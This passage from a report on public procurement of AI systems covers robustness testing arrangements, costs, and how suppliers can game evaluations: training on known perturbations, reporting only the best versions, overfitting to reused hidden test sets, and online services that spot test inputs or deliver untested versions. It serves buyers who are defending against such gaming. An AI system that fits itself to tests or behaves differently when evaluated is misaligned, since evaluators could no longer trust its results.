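| 2 | 1,103 | 0 | 90% | 88.6% | 93 |
| 3 (minimum 85%) | 1,066 | 0 | 87% | 85.4% | 84 |
| 4 | 1,005 | 0 | 82% | 80.2% | 68 |
| 5 | 907 | 0 | 74% | 72.0% | 43 |

B passes at severity 3, although on these assumed counts it misses 38 of the 122 photographs that show damage. An agency that cares most about missed damage should set a separate minimum for the last column and add enough photographs of damaged roads to measure it precisely.

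## Who runs the tests, who pays, and how results are kept honest

The road agency would get the most trustworthy comparison of bidders A and B by running both classifiers itself on photographs that neither supplier has seen. This is cheap for a road classifier but not for an AI agent, so buyers of agents would benefit more from having one public body run a test for all of them. Under any arrangement, a supplier may find ways to improve its curve without improving its product, and the remedies take money or time, or make the testing less open.

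### Four ways to arrange the testing

| | Access to the system | Secrecy of test data | Incentives | Speed | Cost for each further buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier tests and reports | Full | None | Gains from a flattering result | Often ready before the tender | None, if buyers accept the same report |
| Buyer tests on its own data | Delivered software or an interface | High | Wants the truth, but also wants to finish | Depends on its staff | Full cost |
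| Independent laboratory tests | Delivered software or an interface | High | May want to please whoever pays | Depends on its queue | Full cost, unless buyers share results |
| Public body tests for many buyers | One fixed interface | High at first, lower with reuse | No stake in the sale | Slow to set up, then ready before tenders | Almost none |

Testers, like suppliers, can have awkward incentives. Brown and colleagues warn that evaluators who worry about cost and schedule can easily take shortcuts when they create test sets. A laboratory that bidders choose and pay may lose business by being strict, so the agency should choose the laboratory itself. Agencies can also combine in-house and outside testing, as the Home Office did when it tested bidders' face-matching algorithms itself and then used an outside laboratory.

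The best-known shared test is the face recognition evaluation run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. Any organisation worldwide can take part for free, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. Developers send in their software, NIST runs it on images the developers have not seen, and anyone can read the results.

Sharing tests saves labelling costs on the road contract and run costs on agents. If four suppliers bid for the road contract and each labels its own 1,225 photographs and runs the 31 test conditions, they spend about $2,830 each, or $11,320 in total. The agency could test all four on a single labelled set for about $3,970, plus staff time, and would also get the more precise paired comparison. For agents, most of the money goes on runs. If five public bodies each tested the same two agents at the assumed $124,000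 per agent, they would spend $1.24 million in total, while one shared test would cost $248,000.

A curve is easier to share than a single score, because each buyer can apply its own operating conditions to it. An agency with the sharper mix of photographs would choose A and one with the blurrier mix would choose B, both using the same published results. Sharing works only if the agencies' roads and cameras are similar enough to those in the test.

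### Training for the test

A supplier that knows which perturbations the evaluator will use can add them to its training data, so it is important to know how far any improvement in test results extends to other conditions.

Much of the research uses ImageNet-C, a test set of ImageNet photographs altered by 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained model made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. They then tested versions of the same network that had also been trained on various kinds of altered images.

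| Added training images | Error on known corruptions (%) | Error on new corruptions (%) | Share of the gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of changes) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix (mixtures of common changes) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (artistic styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (squares of noise) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |

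AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on the known corruptions, but AugMix leads by 4.2 percentage points on the new ones. A buyer who tested only the known corruptions could not tell them apart.

Suppliers forbidden to train on the exact test perturbations can still raise their scores by training on similar ones. In one experiment by Mintun and colleagues, training on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of an image improved performance on motion blur, although none of the training images had been blurred. Performance on a corruption improved even when only a small fraction of the training images resembled it. However, five robust models that did not rely mainly on altered training images did not do consistently worse on the new set of corruptions, so a good score on familiar corruptions can reflect real robustness.

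Later work shows how much a supplier could gain from knowing the exact perturbations. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures. A large model classified 45.2% of the tiled photographs correctly, and 80.6% after further training on different photographs with the same six distortions. On photographs partly covered with pieces of other images, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The researchers did this extra training to check that the test was solvable, but a supplier could train a model the same way to win a contract.

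Training against one corruption can also make a model worse at handling others. *AR2* (2025), which presents a method for repairing image classifiers, reports that repaired models became less robust in 72 of 210 cases on ImageNet-C and kept or improved their robustness in the other 138.

A and B can still reasonably train on blurred photographs, because the agency's vans produce blur and the agency should want classifiers that can handle it. The training misleads the agency only if artificial blur differs from real blur, or if the agency treats a good blur curve as evidence that the classifier can handle rain and glare. The agency can therefore publish the kinds and strengths of perturbation but keep the test photographs secret.

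The tender can also leave some uncertainty about which kinds of perturbation will be tested. For example, it could list ten and state that the evaluator will draw six by lot after bids close. Every bidder would face the same six but would have a reason to prepare for all ten. Mintun and colleagues found that broader training methods generally carried over better to new corruptions.

If a supplier does its own testing, the buyer can ask it to report results separately for conditions that appeared in training and conditions that did not. *RESBev* (2026), a study of driving perception, does this with five disturbances of each kind, including fog in the first group and snow in the second.

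### Reporting only the best results

A supplier can also mislead a buyer with accurate figures. If A reported only severities 0 to 2, its average accuracy would be 92.0%, compared with 91.0% for B. But over all six severities, A averages 78.5% and B 86.0%. The agency can prevent this by fixing the severity scale in the tender and rejecting incomplete curves.

A supplier that tests many versions and reports only the luckiest is harder to catch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare anonymous answers from two language models. Some companies could test several versions privately and withhold the weaker scores. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The researchers propose publishing every score, banning retractions, and limiting how many versions a company can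 test at once. These remedies make sense even though some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

Luck can raise a score enough to decide a tender. Suppose a supplier tests 27 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and uses a separate set of 1,225 photographs for each. The best score will be about 87% on average, the same as B's score at severity 3. The gain is smaller if all the versions classify the same photographs, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

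NIST makes it difficult to hide a bad result. Under its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST publishes all results with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software. The road agency could apply the same rule by accepting one version from each bidder and counting the first valid result.

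### Reusing a hidden test set

A hidden test set gradually loses value even if nobody outside the evaluator's office sees it. A supplier learns from each score whether its latest change helped on those particular photographs. If it keeps the changes that helped and drops the rest, it slowly fits its product to the test set.

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes how Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, limits overfitting to hidden test data. Kaggle divides the hidden data into two parts. Entrants see their scores on one part during the competition and on the other only at the end. The paper also notes that by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

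The evaluation process that Brown and colleagues describe carries this risk too. A developer may update its model and resubmit it until the evaluator is satisfied. If the evaluator reuses the same photographs each time, a model may eventually pass because its developer has adapted it to them.

A robustness curve may leak more information about a test than a single score does, because it contains many results. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated attacks on four collections of language-model tests. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules that seemed to work. In one setting, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, it saw a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well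 on all of them.

| Average over the four collections | Overall records only | Scores for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and fresh data (points) | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Attacks that came first on reused data but not on fresh data | 49% | 95% |

Allouah and Duchi also proved how much test data an evaluator needs, in the worst case, to keep the best scores accurate. The amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there is a single score, but with the square root when there are enough separate scores. In the second case, a hundredfold increase in submissions requires about ten times as much data.

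A single tender faces much less danger than these results suggest. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, while A and B might each make one or two. Neighbouring points on a blur curve also carry overlapping information, so 31 test conditions probably reveal less than 31 unrelated tasks. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little serious overfitting from ordinary use. The danger is greater for a public body that publishes full curves from the same test set for years.

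The simplest remedy is to use fresh data in each round, which would cost the road agency another $2,450 for labels. If new data are too expensive, the evaluator can limit its feedback, for example by releasing only a pass or fail result until it retires the test set. NIST limits developers to one software submission every four months, partly to slow down tuning to the test data, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*. NIST still applies this limit to its main face recognition tests.

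### Testing the version the buyer will use

Even a perfect test is of little use to a buyer if the supplier delivers a different system from the one tested. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model ranked on Chatbot Arena matched the one available to customers. NIST's agreement also allows developers to submit software that is not in commercial use. A high NIST rank therefore shows what a developer can build, but a buyer still has to confirm that it is getting the algorithm NIST tested.

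In the strictest solution, the supplier delivers the model and the evaluator runs it on isolated computers. NIST requires compiled software that works through a published interface, so developers need not reveal their source code. NIST checks that the software gives the same outputs on its machines as on the developer's. The software must not contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all tests of that organisation's software and deletes the organisation's reports.

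Isolation is impossible if the supplier offers only an online service. The supplier could then store the test photographs, or recognise them and send them to a better model. The agency can make this harder by mixing test photographs into its ordinary work and never announcing when it is testing.

Spot checks can reveal a changed version cheaply. The evaluator keeps the accepted classifier's answers to a set of photographs and later runs the same photographs through the version in service. If an unannounced update changes 4% of the answers, a random sample of 75 photographs has a 95% chance of including at least one changed answer. The photographs don't need labels, because the evaluator only compares the old answers with the new ones. The set should include blurred photographs, because retrained versions are more likely to differ on them. The method doesn't work for most agents, whose answers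 vary from run to run.

### What secrecy costs

Hidden data make a result harder to check, because other researchers cannot repeat the test and a losing bidder cannot tell whether its product or bad labels caused it to fail. In the specimen report, B classified 1,066 of 1,225 photographs correctly at severity 3 and needed 1,061 to pass. If labelling errors had caused six of those correct answers to be marked wrong, B would have been excluded from the competition.

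Participants in NIST's test agree not to file claims over it, which largely rules out legal disputes, although NIST may rerun earlier tests if someone finds errors. A similar waiver would be much harder to defend in a tender, where the test result determines who gets a public contract.

The agency can keep the test photographs secret during the competition and still let bidders challenge a result. Before bids arrive, it can publish a checksum of the photographs and labels, which would expose any later change. After the test, each bidder can receive its own results and ask an independent engineer to check disputed labels. If the agency plans to use new photographs next time, it can release the old ones after the award. Keeping them secret for reuse saves the cost of labeling new ones but leaves bidders with less evidence for an appeal.

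Secrecy also limits how much buyers can learn from each other. Hugging Face points out that AI companies, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for nearly identical test runs because earlier testers published only a final score. It recommends sharing the output for each item in a common format, and argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. But a supplier could also use these detailed outputs to fit its product to a hidden test. Public buyers could share them privately while the test set is in use and publish them once they retire it.

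### Who pays

The European Commission's model clauses put most routine costs on the supplier. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier receives no extra fee for work the clauses require, including any tests in the buyer's environment.

For audits, by contrast, the buyer pays for any auditor it hires. It also owes the supplier a reasonable fee for the costs of cooperating, such as making staff available for interviews, unless the audit finds that the supplier has failed to meet its obligations. If the auditor charges $10,000 and the supplier's costs come to $4,000, the buyer pays $14,000 after a clean audit and $10,000 after one that finds a breach.

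The buyer therefore pays for the auditor even when the supplier is at fault, unless the buyer negotiates a different rule. The clauses also don't distinguish between serious and trivial breaches, so a supplier could lose its fee over incomplete documentation. A buyer might want to link the fee to the robustness threshold instead and require the supplier to pay for any retest after a failure.

The clauses allow one audit per calendar year, or an audit related to a substantial modification. The quarterly retests in the specimen clause would need a separate right, with its own payment terms. The buyer may publish an audit's conclusions, which would let other public bodies learn from a test they did not pay for.

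Suppliers will try to recover their testing costs through their prices, so public buyers eventually pay for testing on losing bids as well as winning ones. Suppose four equally strong firms bid for similar contracts and each spends $20,000 per bid on robustness evidence. Each firm wins one contract in four on average, so it has to recover $80,000 from every contract it wins.

Testing costs are hardest on small firms. The assumed $20,000 is 4% of annual revenue for a firm with $500,000 in sales, but 0.02% for one with $100 million. A small firm may also be unable to wait for a later contract to recover the money. The agency can reduce the burden by testing products itself or by asking only finalists for expensive evidence.

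### Does mandatory reporting narrow competition?

A robustness requirement could cost the public more than it saves if it drives bidders away. Large suppliers can spread the cost of testing over many sales, and may already have tuned their products to the usual tests. A newcomer has to pay for testing before it has any customers. If the requirement discourages one bidder and the winning price of a $1 million contract rises by 5% as a result, the extra $50,000 would cancel most of the $56,050 that the artificial tests are worth on the earlier assumptions. Under the Executive Office of the President's memo M-25-22, agencies are to keep their test data from suppliers and, where appropriate, to seek out new entrants.

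But a buyer without test results has to rely on reputation and past contracts, which favour established firms even more. A free public test gives an unknown supplier a credible way to show that its product works. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known US developer, rose rapidly in NIST's ranking of software that searches for a face in a large collection. One success is weak evidence about newcomers in general, and a high rank does not guarantee sales. But the company would have found it much harder to prove its software's accuracy to each police force separately.

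Shared tests can also become barriers. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that new participants must now reach a minimum accuracy at comparing two faces before they can enter the search test. This threshold is based on performance rather than money, but it still delays a firm whose first version falls short.

A law that makes a public test compulsory gives the tester even more influence. Virginia authorised police use of face recognition in 2022, with an expiry date of 1 July 2026, according to Virginia DCJS's *FRT Guide for Agency Reporting Requirements*. The Code of Virginia barred the state's purchasing division from approving a product unless NIST had evaluated it and the algorithm had found at least 98% of true matches on one or more relevant NIST datasets. Police forces therefore didn't each have to pay for their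 own accuracy test, and suppliers didn't have to repeat it for every customer.

The rule had two weaknesses that a robustness requirement should avoid. First, a product could qualify on a single relevant dataset. According to WUSA9, the American Civil Liberties Union of Virginia objected that laboratory tests did not reflect poor lighting or photographs taken at an angle. Separate minimum scores for dim and angled images would have answered much of this objection.

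The other weakness was dependence on a single tester. Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* lists a report that NIST put its face and iris tests on hold for a system upgrade. During such a pause, a new firm cannot get a required result that its established competitors already have. A buyer can keep the competition open by accepting public results where they exist and offering to test the other bidders itself.
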